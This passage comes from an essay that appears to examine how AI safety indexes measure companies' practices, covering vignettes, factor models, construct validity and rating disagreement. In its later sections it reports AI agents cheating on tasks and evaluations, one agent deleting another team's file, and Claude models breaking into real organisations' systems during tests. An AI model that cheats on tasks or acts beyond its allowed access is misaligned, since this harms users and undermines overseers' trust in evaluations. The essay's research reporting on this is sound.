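Alder rated itself above Maple and below Oak, so its code is 5. Birch rated itself above Larch and below Maple, so its code is 3. The codes reverse the order of the two companies. If their own frameworks also contain ten equally important safeguards, Alder has seven or eight of them working and Birch has four or five.

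The codes only rank companies, so the gap between 3 and 5 may differ in size from the gap between 5 and 7. A company's rank can also be ambiguous. If Birch had rated itself 5, it would have tied with both Maple and Oak, and its code could have been anything from 4 to 6. Adding fictional companies makes the scale finer, with up to 2*J* + 1 codes for *J* of them, but only if they are close to the real companies' levels. For example, Larch would not help distinguish the companies in the index if they all had at least six safeguards working.

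In this example, the compilers would do better to ask each company how many safeguards it has working. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, similarly concedes that an eye chart is a better test of eyesight than vignettes, but costs more. It recommends vignettes chiefly for concepts that respondents can judge only vaguely but researchers can illustrate with concrete cases. One such concept might be how much power a company's safety staff have to delay a release. A vignette could describe a fictional company where the head of safety asked for two more weeks of testing and the chief executive granted one.

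Recoding is done separately for each respondent, so it works with nine companies, or even two. But this also means that careless answers aren't averaged out. If Birch's engineer misread the description of Maple, the mistake carries over into Birch's recoded answer.

### When the correction fails

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each respondent uses the scale the same way for themselves as for the fictional cases. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents understand the level described in each vignette the same way, apart from random error.

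Suppose Birch's staff overrate Birch by *s* points and fictional companies by *v* points. The correction in effect subtracts *v* from their rating of Birch, which leaves an error of *s* − *v*. If the staff are equally lenient towards everyone, response consistency holds and the error disappears. But if they overrate Birch by 1.5 points and underrate the fictional companies by 0.5, response consistency fails and the correction increases the error from 1.5 points to 2.

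*Anchoring Vignettes* argues that the correction will usually help, because the same person, with the same biases, rates both themselves and the fictional cases. That is reasonable for a health survey, where nobody gains from appearing healthier than the fictional people. But a company in a public ranking has an incentive to rate itself above fictional companies such as Maple, and its staff could easily work out what those companies are for.

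Vignette equivalence can fail in ways researchers don't expect. King and colleagues considered describing a very healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometres. In interviews in sub-Saharan Africa, some people found the idea of such a long run so odd that they doubted the runner's sanity, and they judged this person to be in worse health than one who managed only five.

Something similar could happen with safety frameworks. A respondent who, like Google, counted only the safeguards that current models require would rate a fictional company that has all four safeguards it needs above one that has eight but lacks an essential safeguard. Someone who counted every safeguard would reverse that order, and adjusting cut points cannot resolve the disagreement. Researchers can at least look for respondents who rank the vignettes in an unexpected order.

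Economists have tested both assumptions on older people in England who rated their own mental and physical abilities. To test response consistency, they used objective measures of those abilities to work out how people applied the scale to themselves, and compared this with how the same people applied it to the vignettes. To test vignette equivalence, they checked whether some kinds of people saw a larger gap between two vignettes than others did. The data contradicted both assumptions, although response consistency for mental abilities passed a less demanding test. Vignettes may still have made these ratings more accurate, but they can't have removed all the bias.

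Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues devised a more direct test in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. Members of an internet panel described their own health and rated it. In a later interview, the researchers asked them to rate vignettes that were really descriptions of their own health. People who use the scale consistently should give about the same rating both times. An index could use this design by turning a company's account of its own practices into an anonymous vignette for its staff to rate, though they might recognise distinctive details.

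### A model for groups of firms

With many organisations and several questions about the same construct, researchers can look for differences in the answers themselves, without vignettes. The usual tool is a multi-group factor model. For organisation *i* in group *g*, the answer to question *j* is

xᵢⱼ = νⱼg + λⱼg ηᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here ηᵢ is again the organisation's true level of practice, which the model treats as a hidden factor behind all the answers. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when practice improves by one unit. The intercept ν is the answer to expect from an organisation at level zero, and ε is random error. (For questions with only a few possible answers, a version of the model uses cut points instead of intercepts.)

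Researchers then test how much of the model is the same in every group:

| Condition | What is the same in every group | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which questions reflect which construct | Only the general pattern, not the numbers |
| Metric invariance | Also the loadings | How practice relates to other things, such as a firm's size |
| Scalar invariance | Also the intercepts | Average levels of practice |

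Suppose banks and hospitals that use AI are asked how thoroughly they check a system before using it. The loading is 0.5 in both groups, but the intercept is 1 for banks and 3 for hospitals. A bank at level 8 and a hospital at level 4 would both be expected to answer 5. Metric invariance holds, so a researcher could still find out whether larger organisations check more thoroughly, and whether size matters more among banks than among hospitals. But scalar invariance fails, so comparing the average answers of banks and hospitals would be misleading.

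Temperature scales differ in the same way. A rise of one degree is equally large in Celsius and Kelvin, but 20 degrees Celsius is much warmer than 20 kelvin. Fahrenheit degrees are a different size, so comparing Celsius with Fahrenheit would fail the metric condition too.

To test each condition, researchers fit the model twice, once with the loadings or intercepts free to differ between groups and once with them forced to be equal. If the second version fits clearly worse, the condition does not hold. According to *A Meeting Report*, an account of a 2018 conference hosted by the OECD, formal tests very often reject the assumption that people in different countries understand and answer survey questions in the same way. If only a few questions work differently between groups, researchers can sometimes still compare the groups by letting the loadings or intercepts vary for those questions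 alone.

Passing the test does not rule out every bias. If hospitals overstate their practice by *c* units on every question, their expected answer to question *j* becomes νⱼ + λⱼ(η + *c*), the same as for honest hospitals whose practice is *c* units better. The model can detect a question that is out of line with the others, but not a bias that affects them all alike, such as a legal department's habit of toning down every answer.

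### Why nine companies are too few

Applying the model to an AI index would mean treating each company as a group, because the aim is to find out whether individual companies answer differently. Each company sends one reply, so nine companies answering 35 rating questions would supply at most 315 answers. The model has an intercept and a loading for every question in every company. That makes 630 unknowns, plus the nine levels of practice that the compilers want to measure, so infinitely many solutions would fit the answers perfectly.

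Even if the loadings are assumed equal, a researcher still has to estimate 315 intercepts, plus the loadings and the levels of practice, from only 315 answers. Sorting the companies into larger groups does not help either. With only three Chinese companies, for instance, a researcher can hardly tell whether answers to two questions are correlated among Chinese companies in general or whether one company happened to score high on both.

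This model is more likely to work on surveys of firms that use AI. The British survey of terms for AI assurance, for example, had about 190 respondents per industry on average. Researchers often want at least 100 or 200 respondents in each group, so a survey of that size with a dozen questions on safety practice could test whether answers from banks and hospitals mean the same. Writers of questionnaires for leading AI developers could then avoid questions that failed the test. A question that passed might still fail among the developers, because their work is very different.

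The World Management Survey, which covers management practices at more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals, is large enough to analyse different types of organisation separately. Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021), in *World Management Survey at 18*, did this for factories, public hospitals and public schools. In each group they found one strong factor behind the scores, so an organisation that scored high on one practice tended to score high on the others. This is the kind of similarity that configural invariance requires, but it does not show that a score of 3 means equally good management in a school and a factory.

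### One grid for every firm

The World Management Survey deals with differing cut points mainly by not letting managers choose the scores. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed the method with the consulting firm McKinsey and first used it in 2004. *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works.

An interviewer telephones a factory manager and talks for about 45 minutes about 18 practices. The questions are open, such as "Tell me how you monitor your production process", rather than whether the factory monitors production daily. The interviewer then asks which measures the manager uses and what a visitor walking around the factory could tell about each person's performance, and continues until the description is detailed enough to score from 1 to 5 on a written grid. A factory gets 1 for monitoring if it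 tracks performance haphazardly and its measures do not show whether it is meeting its goals. It gets 5 if it tracks performance continuously and keeps all staff informed with visual displays.

The managers don't know they are being scored, and the interviewers don't know how well the firm is doing. The interviewers are mostly business students who train together, and they interview firms in more than one country, which makes it easier to notice if someone scores one country more leniently.

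In almost three quarters of the interviews, a second person listened in and scored the conversation independently. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.887. At 222 firms, a different interviewer also spoke to a different plant manager, and the scores from the two interviews correlated at only 0.51. Scorers who hear the same description therefore largely agree, and most of the variation comes from who is interviewed and what they say. Some of this variation is real, because two plants of the same firm may differ.

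A single grid removes differences in how managers use a scale, but not differences in what they know or are willing to disclose. A manager can still describe a system that exists mainly on paper. There is some evidence that this is not a large problem in factories. A researcher visited 23 British aerospace firms, interviewed up to three more people at each, and produced scores that correlated at 0.89 with those from the telephone interviews.

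Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2016), in *International Data on Measuring Management Practices*, put the cost of this method at $400 to $500 per interview, compared with about $35 for each reply to the US Census Bureau's tick-box survey of factories. They consider the interviews more accurate, because interviewers can ask for examples and people filling in a form may misread questions or rush. The total cost would be small for an AI index. Five interviews at each of nine companies would cost $22,500 at the higher price, although interviewers who understand AI evaluations would probably charge more than business students.

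### What managers thought of their own firms

In a round that covered more than 4,000 firms, interviewers ended each interview by asking managers to use the scale themselves. The managers rated their firm's overall management from 1 to 5, leaving out their own performance so that modesty would not affect the answer. Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues (2007) report in *Management Practice & Productivity* that these ratings were "not well-correlated" with the interviewers' scores or with the firm's business performance. This was true in every region, and in both well-managed and badly managed firms.

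In the 2012 analysis, firms that interviewers scored one point higher had roughly a quarter more sales per employee, after adjusting for country, industry, capital and staff education. The managers had evidently given the interviewers useful information about their firms, but the managers' own ratings reflected little of it.

Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues conclude that most firms do not try to compare their management with that of others. A manager who has seen only one or two factories has little basis for deciding what a 3 should be, so cut points are likely to vary widely. Part of the weak correlation must come from random error, since one rating contains more of it than an average of 18 scores. Anchoring vignettes could have helped to separate the two explanations. If the managers had also rated three fictional factories, and their recoded ratings had closely followed the interviewers'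 scores, differing cut points would have been the main problem.

Staff at leading AI companies probably know more about their competitors than these managers did, because they read each other's system cards and change employers often. They also have stronger reasons to rate themselves highly. An index could avoid both problems by asking a company to describe what it does and having trained people score the description. On emergency response, for example, an interviewer might ask how the company would withdraw a dangerous model, when it last did so and who made the decision. The company could score 1 if nobody has the authority to withdraw a model, 3 if a written plan gives someone that authority but staff have never rehearsed the plan, and 5 if they have rehearsed it within the past year and fixed the faults they found.

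Such a grid would be more informative if it followed the *D-WMS*, a newer version of the World Management Survey, which scores three things separately for each practice: whether the organisation has put it in place, whether people use it and whether anyone monitors it. A company with an excellent emergency plan that nobody has opened since its approval would then get one high score and two low ones, instead of a single 3 that could describe many different situations.

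A grid also needs some agreement about what counts as good practice. The management survey leaves out strategy, pricing and innovation because its designers did not think they could say which approaches are better. A grid for AI companies would have to leave out disputed practices too, or its scores would partly measure agreement with whoever wrote it.

The hardest conditions to reproduce would be that the interviewers had no preconceptions about the firms and the firms did not know they were being scored. Bloom and Van Reenen's team chose medium-sized firms partly because the business press rarely covers them. Everyone qualified to interview OpenAI or Anthropic already has an opinion of the company, and the companies would know they were being scored. After the first edition, they could also guess much of the scoring grid. The compilers could remove names from the transcripts and give them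 to scorers who had not taken part in the interviews. They could then check how well this had worked by asking the scorers to guess which company each transcript came from.

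## Whether a safety score measures safety practice

A company's safety score could reflect something other than its safety practice, such as how much it publishes or how closely its policies match the compilers' opinions. This could happen even if every company understood each question the same way, answered truthfully and faced equally strict graders. The problem is one of construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Psychologists have studied construct validity since the 1950s.

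### How to judge a measure without a standard to check it against

Psychologists can't check an anxiety test against a known standard, the way a kitchen scale can be checked with a known weight. For such cases, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed stating a theory of how the quality being measured, called the construct, relates to other things, and then checking whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. For example, scores on an anxiety test should fall after successful treatment. If they don't, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the treatment, and a single result rarely shows which.

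Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of how test scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. A spelling test, for example, may measure spelling well but intelligence poorly. He described two ways an interpretation can fail. The test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or the scores may depend on something unrelated, as when a mathematics test written in difficult English also measures reading. He also wanted researchers to consider the consequences of using a test, though some of his colleagues thought that was a separate issue.

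The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2001), distinguish between a broad idea such as democracy, the definition a researcher adopts, the indicators chosen for that definition, and the scores of individual countries. If one researcher defines democracy only by fair elections and another also includes economic equality, their scores will differ however carefully they collect data.

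Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas to computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). One of their examples is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospitals treated this as a measure of need. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so they had to be sicker to qualify. The software predicted costs well, but cost was a poor measure of need. Similarly, an index that scores what AI companies publish could record their publications accurately but be a poor measure of their safety practices.

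This research suggests checking whether the compilers of an AI index have defined what they are measuring, whether the items cover it and little else, whether separate measures of it agree, and whether the scores predict what they should.

### What three indexes claim to measure

| | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | SaferAI's ratings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
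| Stated subject | How responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced AI | How transparent companies are | What safety frameworks commit companies to |
| Evidence | Public material and a survey | Reports from seven companies; reports the compilers wrote for six others | The frameworks alone |
| Items | 37, in six domains | 100 | 65, in four dimensions |
| Weights | Equal for domains; up to each grader within a domain | One point per item | Fixed for items; equal for dimensions |
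| Highest score | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Mistral, 0.33 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Cohere, 8% |

The Transparency Index is the clearest about what it measures, since an outsider can see directly whether a company has published something. SaferAI has described what it rates in two ways. Its website, as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, offers ratings of companies' "risk management practices". Stelling and colleagues, who work there, write more cautiously that they score documents. A company with excellent internal routines but a thin written framework should do well if SaferAI rates practices and badly if it rates documents.

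The AI Safety Index is the hardest of the three to define because its overall score averages six domains, mixing what companies do with what they promise and publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Risk Assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, and Safety Frameworks covers what they have promised. Current Harms covers how their models behave and what damage they have done, and Information Sharing covers openness.

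The institute's items also leave out some of what most people would call safety practice. The institute cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it, and it acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture. Other items have little to do with practice. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and a company could refuse to do so even if it ran the best tests in the industry.

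Even a well-defined score can vary for unexpected reasons. Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that developers selling to other businesses are much more transparent than the rest. On the items about how companies build their models, including the data they use, the four business suppliers scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine developers. This may simply be because business customers ask for more documents. The score is still a fair measure of transparency, but it is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes safety.

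### Items that reflect a quality and items that add up

How much a missing item matters depends on how the items relate to what the score is meant to measure. A pupil who becomes better at spelling should do better on every spelling test, so results on different tests should correlate, and a teacher can drop one test out of 20 with little loss. Statisticians say that such items reflect the quality being measured.

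Socio-economic status, by contrast, is made up of the items researchers use to measure it, often income, education and occupation. Someone who loses a well-paid job falls in status while their education stays the same. The items therefore need not correlate, and leaving one out changes what the total means. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox warned in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement* (1991) against applying the rules for the spelling tests to measures of this second kind.

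AI safety indexes are mostly additive, meaning that they add up separate practices. A company does not automatically get a bug bounty or a whistleblowing policy by becoming "safer", and it can have either without the other. In SaferAI's ratings, xAI scores 22 per cent on identifying risks and 5 per cent on treating them, while Microsoft scores 7 and 28 per cent. This reversal would be alarming if both scores measured the same skill, as two spelling tests do, but in an additive index it just means that the two companies have written about different things.

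In such an index, the weights help define what the score measures. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which puts Meta at 21 per cent and Google DeepMind at 20. If it raised the weight of risk treatment to 35 per cent and divided the rest equally among the other three, Google DeepMind would be narrowly ahead. Neither weighting is wrong, because no fact about the companies determines how much risk treatment should count.

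An index that adds up points also needs a rule for practices that can substitute for each other. Stelling and colleagues sometimes give full credit for the stronger of two approaches, so a company without robust internal evaluations can make up for this with good external ones. If they had just added the points, a company that did both adequately would have scored the same as a company that did one very well and neglected the other.

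Domain weights affect the AI Safety Index's ranking less than its design suggests. OpenAI's letter grade is at least as good as Google DeepMind's in all six domains, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's, so no set of weights could put Meta above Google DeepMind or Google DeepMind above OpenAI. Anthropic leads in five domains, and OpenAI leads slightly in the sixth, Risk Assessment.

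The same pattern would appear if one quality, such as a serious attitude to safety, lay behind all six grades, if graders formed a general impression of each company and carried it from one domain to the next, or if more open companies gave graders more to reward in every domain. Outsiders can't test these explanations, because the institute keeps the seven experts' individual grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, published all of their individual grades.

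### How closely two rankings agree

If two indexes measure the same thing, they should rank companies in a similar order. Five companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders by ranking the five in each index and squaring the difference between each company's two ranks.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Rank | SaferAI | Rank | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
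|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 20% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 21% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 16% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 2. For *n* companies without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. A value of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks when there are only five companies, because they can be ranked in only 120 orders. Five of those orders (the identical one and the four that swap two neighbours) give 0.9 or more, so two lists in random order would agree this well about 4 per cent of the time.

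The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the data. SaferAI's ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI one percentage point apart, and swapping them would lower the correlation to 0.8. Meta and Google DeepMind are also one point apart, and swapping them would raise it to 1. Removing xAI, which is last on both lists, would lower it to 0.8. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its order may have changed.

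xAI is last of these five in the Transparency Index as well, and a shared last place can make two lists look more alike than they are. Even if the other four companies were in exactly reverse order on two lists, the squared differences would be 9, 1, 1 and 9, and ρ would be 0 instead of −1. High agreement would be hard to interpret in any case, because the Transparency Index isn't meant to measure safety practice.

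The main rival explanation is probably the rankings' shared reliance on published text, rather than chance. The compilers of both read many of the same documents, and a company that employs more people to write clear policies may do well on both. SaferAI also supplied the indicators and evidence for the Future of Life Institute's Safety Frameworks domain, although the institute's own experts gave the grades. That overlap alone doesn't produce the result, since the other five domains put these companies in the same order, but the effect of relying on published text is harder to remove.

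AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker, scored Google DeepMind at 20 per cent and Meta at 5 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. They attribute the difference to scope, because they scored the companies' frameworks while AI Lab Watch also considered research and other evidence. Meta's framework contained firmer commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

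### What six sustainability ratings have in common

Investors have compared companies on loosely defined qualities for longer than AI researchers have, and across many more companies. Agencies rate firms on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ESG ratings that six leading agencies gave to the same 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate above 0.9.

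Anyone can check a credit rating against whether the borrower defaults. No comparable event shows which ESG ratings or AI safety indexes are right.

Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories in order to find out where the disagreement came from. They divided it into three parts:

- Scope accounted for 38 per cent. One agency may include a firm's lobbying, for example, and another may leave it out.
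- Measurement accounted for 56 per cent. Two agencies may both rate how a firm treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
- Weight accounted for 6 per cent. Two agencies may agree on a firm's lobbying and its treatment of workers, but give them different importance.

The AI indexes differ in scope. The Future of Life Institute grades military use, Wan and colleagues ask about training data, and SaferAI considers neither as such. Readers can see these differences if the indexes publish their lists of items. Differences in measurement are harder to spot because two indexes can use the same heading for different evidence. Under "risk assessment", one might count a company's promise to test and another the tests it reports. The small contribution of weighting is consistent with the AI Safety Index, where changing the domain weights would barely affect the top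 four.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that viewed a firm favourably overall tended to give it better marks in individual categories than other agencies did. The same kind of general impression could explain why the domain grades in the AI Safety Index correlate so strongly. The institute could check for this by publishing anonymous individual grades, or by having separate people grade each domain.

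The correlation of 0.9 could be due to chance. Even if two AI indexes agreed no better than the average pair of ESG ratings, a sample of five companies would show a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in six, by a standard approximation. Berg and colleagues could rule out that kind of luck because they had 924 firms.

### When silence lowers the grade

When a company has published nothing about a practice, graders have to choose whether to give no credit, leave the item out of the score or guess.

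Suppose graders give no credit for undisclosed practices. A company earns a point only if it has a practice and discloses it, so its score is the share of practices it has multiplied by the share of those it discloses. Alder has 80 per cent of the practices on the list and discloses half of them, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. Birch has 50 per cent and discloses 90 per cent of them, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell which company has more of the practices. In statistical terms, disclosure and practice are confounded, meaning that their effects on the score can't be separated using the available data.

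Leaving undisclosed items out of the score would be worse, because Alder could then score 100 per cent by disclosing only its good practices, and so could a company with just one good practice. Giving no credit for undisclosed items rewards disclosure, so it is a reasonable rule for an index meant to make companies more open. The score becomes misleading when readers take it as a measure of practice alone.

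Undisclosed safety work is hardly a problem for the Transparency Index, because the index measures disclosure. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about the risks of their models or the steps they take to reduce them. Their low transparency scores are therefore correct, whatever steps they take in private.

Stelling and colleagues defend the no-credit rule for frameworks as well. They concede that a company with strong internal practice may score below one that just documents more, but they chose criteria they think companies should document publicly. On this view, disclosure is part of good risk management, and a secret safeguard deserves less credit because nobody outside the company can rely on it. This position is coherent if readers know that the score also reflects disclosure.

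The Future of Life Institute has no fixed rule for grading companies when evidence is missing. When grading governance at the lower-ranked companies, some of its experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. An absence of reports may mean that staff are content, that they are afraid to speak, or that no journalist has looked.

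xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place between the last two editions shows how hard it can be to separate the two causes. Because xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, the experts had less information from the company. But they also had new reasons to mark it down, including reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. The published grades do not reveal how far xAI would have fallen if it had answered.

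Mistral raised a different objection to its last place. It told Axios that the index penalises companies for releasing their models' weights, which lets customers add whatever safety controls they need. This is partly fair, because one indicator assesses whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by further training, which is very difficult once they have the weights. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release weights, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. A company that releases weights can still test a model beforehand and publish a safety framework.

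### Cheating rates as an outside check

Another test of the AI Safety Index is whether companies that score well on it release better-behaved models, as might be expected if it measures safety practice. Results published in December 2026 allow a rough comparison.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

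InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Z.ai's open-weight model among the worst performers. According to Faisal, the four open-weight models had rates between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent, which places Z.ai between Google DeepMind's best model and xAI.

| Company | Rank in the AI Safety Index, among these five | Lowest reported rate | Another of its models |
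|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Z.ai | 4 | 16.6–44.1% | – |
| xAI | 5 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |

If each company's best model represents it, OpenAI and Anthropic swap ranks and the others keep theirs, so the correlation is again 0.9. But the index has no rule for which model should represent a company. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google DeepMind, the company drops from third to last, the squared rank differences add up to 8, and the correlation falls to 0.6.

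The rates for Google DeepMind's two models are further apart than those for the best models of OpenAI and xAI. The index gives each company one score, so it can't explain differences between models from the same company. Some rates are also imprecise. Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which nearly reaches GPT-6.2 Sol's rate at one end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the other.

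The ranking changes when a benchmark tests a different kind of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Someone who wanted to confirm or refute the index could probably find a benchmark to support their case.

The instructions that testers give a model also affect how often it cheats. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict warnings lowered the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when warned. Because models react so differently, rewording the instructions can change how they rank. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier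 model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

Even a perfect match between the two rankings would have several possible explanations. Wealthy companies with many skilled researchers can both train models that cheat less and write better safety documents, even if the documents don't influence the training. Part of the match could also be circular, because the AI Safety Index already includes model behaviour through its Current Harms domain, which uses several safety benchmarks and the companies' record of incidents.

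A mismatch would be equally hard to interpret. A company may follow good practice with a badly behaved model, for example by warning customers that it cheats and monitoring it closely. Another may have a well-behaved model because of a lucky choice in training. A company's practice could also have changed between 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and November, the date of Gray Swan's results for the newest OpenAI and Google models.

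The institute could learn more from such comparisons by predicting specific results in advance. For example, it could predict that companies with high grades for internal testing will find serious faults before outsiders do. This fits the theory better than a prediction about cheating in general, because testing is supposed to find faults. With only nine companies, the institute would still need many such faults, over several years, to have convincing evidence.

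### Rankings that change what they rank

Some defenders of safety indexes care more about incentives than exact measurement. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" against commercial incentives to neglect safety. A rough ranking may be enough for this purpose. If executives are embarrassed that their company ranks seventh and improve its testing, the index has done some good even if the company should have ranked fifth.

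Some evidence suggests that ratings have this effect. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred firms that received environmental ratings from an outside agency. Firms that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than others did, especially in highly regulated industries. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing "internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies had taken part. He is not a neutral source, though, and a company can take part in a survey without testing its models more thoroughly.

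One objection, which Ema and colleagues also raised about ranking the Hiroshima reports, is that companies will try to raise their scores rather than improve safety. David Dranove and colleagues found a similar effect in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals and surgeons began to avoid very sick patients, who would have worsened their figures, and the health of those patients declined. The reports adjusted for how ill patients were, but doctors knew more about their patients than the statisticians did, just as AI companies know more about their practices than graders do.

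AI companies can raise their scores without changing how they build models. Five of the ten indicators in the institute's Information Sharing domain concern signing a commitment or statement, or submitting a report or survey. Companies don't always keep the commitments they sign. Mistral and Z.ai promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither had. The institute's experts still gave companies without frameworks a little credit for signing such commitments, though one expert dismissed the commitments as "generic".

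A company can also write its framework with the scoring criteria in mind. G42 came third in SaferAI's ratings, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The framework may well be better as a result, since the criteria describe what SaferAI considers good risk management, but its high score is still poor evidence that G42 manages risks better than Google DeepMind.

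This objection is weaker against the Transparency Index, because a company that tries to raise its score has to publish more, which is what Wan and colleagues want. For an index of practice, the easiest way to raise a score is often to improve the documents, so a rising score could mean that companies have become safer, better at writing policies, or both.

Education researchers have a way to distinguish such explanations. In a 1991 study, Daniel Koretz and colleagues gave pupils in an American school district a test that covered the same subject as the official one but that teachers had not prepared them for. The pupils did considerably worse, so part of their apparent progress came from familiarity with the official test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a similar reason, so that they do not end up in the models' training data.

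The compilers of a safety index could likewise keep a few indicators secret and score them from public evidence. If companies improved on the published indicators but not on closely related secret ones, they would probably be trying to raise their scores rather than improve their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute has instead kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition so that readers can follow companies over time, but this also means companies know well in advance what the next edition will reward.

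## Checking reported practices against evidence

A company may give a flattering answer because it misread a question or because it wanted a better score, and the published answer looks the same either way. To tell which happened, a reader needs other evidence, such as an inspection, an unpublished document or the company's reaction when someone corrects it. Outsiders have only recently begun to collect such evidence about AI companies.

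### Misreading and favourable reporting

Suppose Birch, which paid its outside tester, ticks yes to the AI Safety Index question about testers with no financial ties. The engineer who filled in the form may have misread "ties", or may have known that fees counted and ticked yes anyway. Four kinds of evidence would help to show which happened.

| Evidence | Suggests misreading | Suggests favourable reporting |
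|---|---|---|
| Direction of the company's errors | Some help it and some hurt it | Nearly all help it |
| Answers from people with no stake, given the same facts | Mostly the same as the company's | Mostly less flattering |
| The company's answer in private | The same as in public | Less flattering |
| Reaction to an explanation of the question | Corrects the answer | Keeps the answer or delays |

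The easiest thing to check is whether a company's errors all favour it, but this can mislead. If misreadings were equally likely to help or hurt a company, ten wrong answers would all favour it only about once in 1,000 times (1/2¹⁰). But the everyday meaning of "independent" is looser than the form's definition, so even a disinterested person would tend to err in Birch's favour. Researchers could test for this by describing Birch's arrangement to 20 people who work elsewhere and asking them the same question. If 18 also ticked yes, the wording would be the likely cause.

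An organisation can report favourably on itself without saying anything false. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration was real, but it doesn't settle what the behaviour showed about the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's point that Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better.

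### When inspectors checked defence contractors

American defence contractors have scored their own computer security for years, and inspectors have later checked some of those scores. Contractors that hold certain sensitive information must follow a standard called NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements. They start with 110 points and subtract one, three or five for each requirement they don't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203.

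In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. According to the US Department of Justice, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP corrected its reported score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

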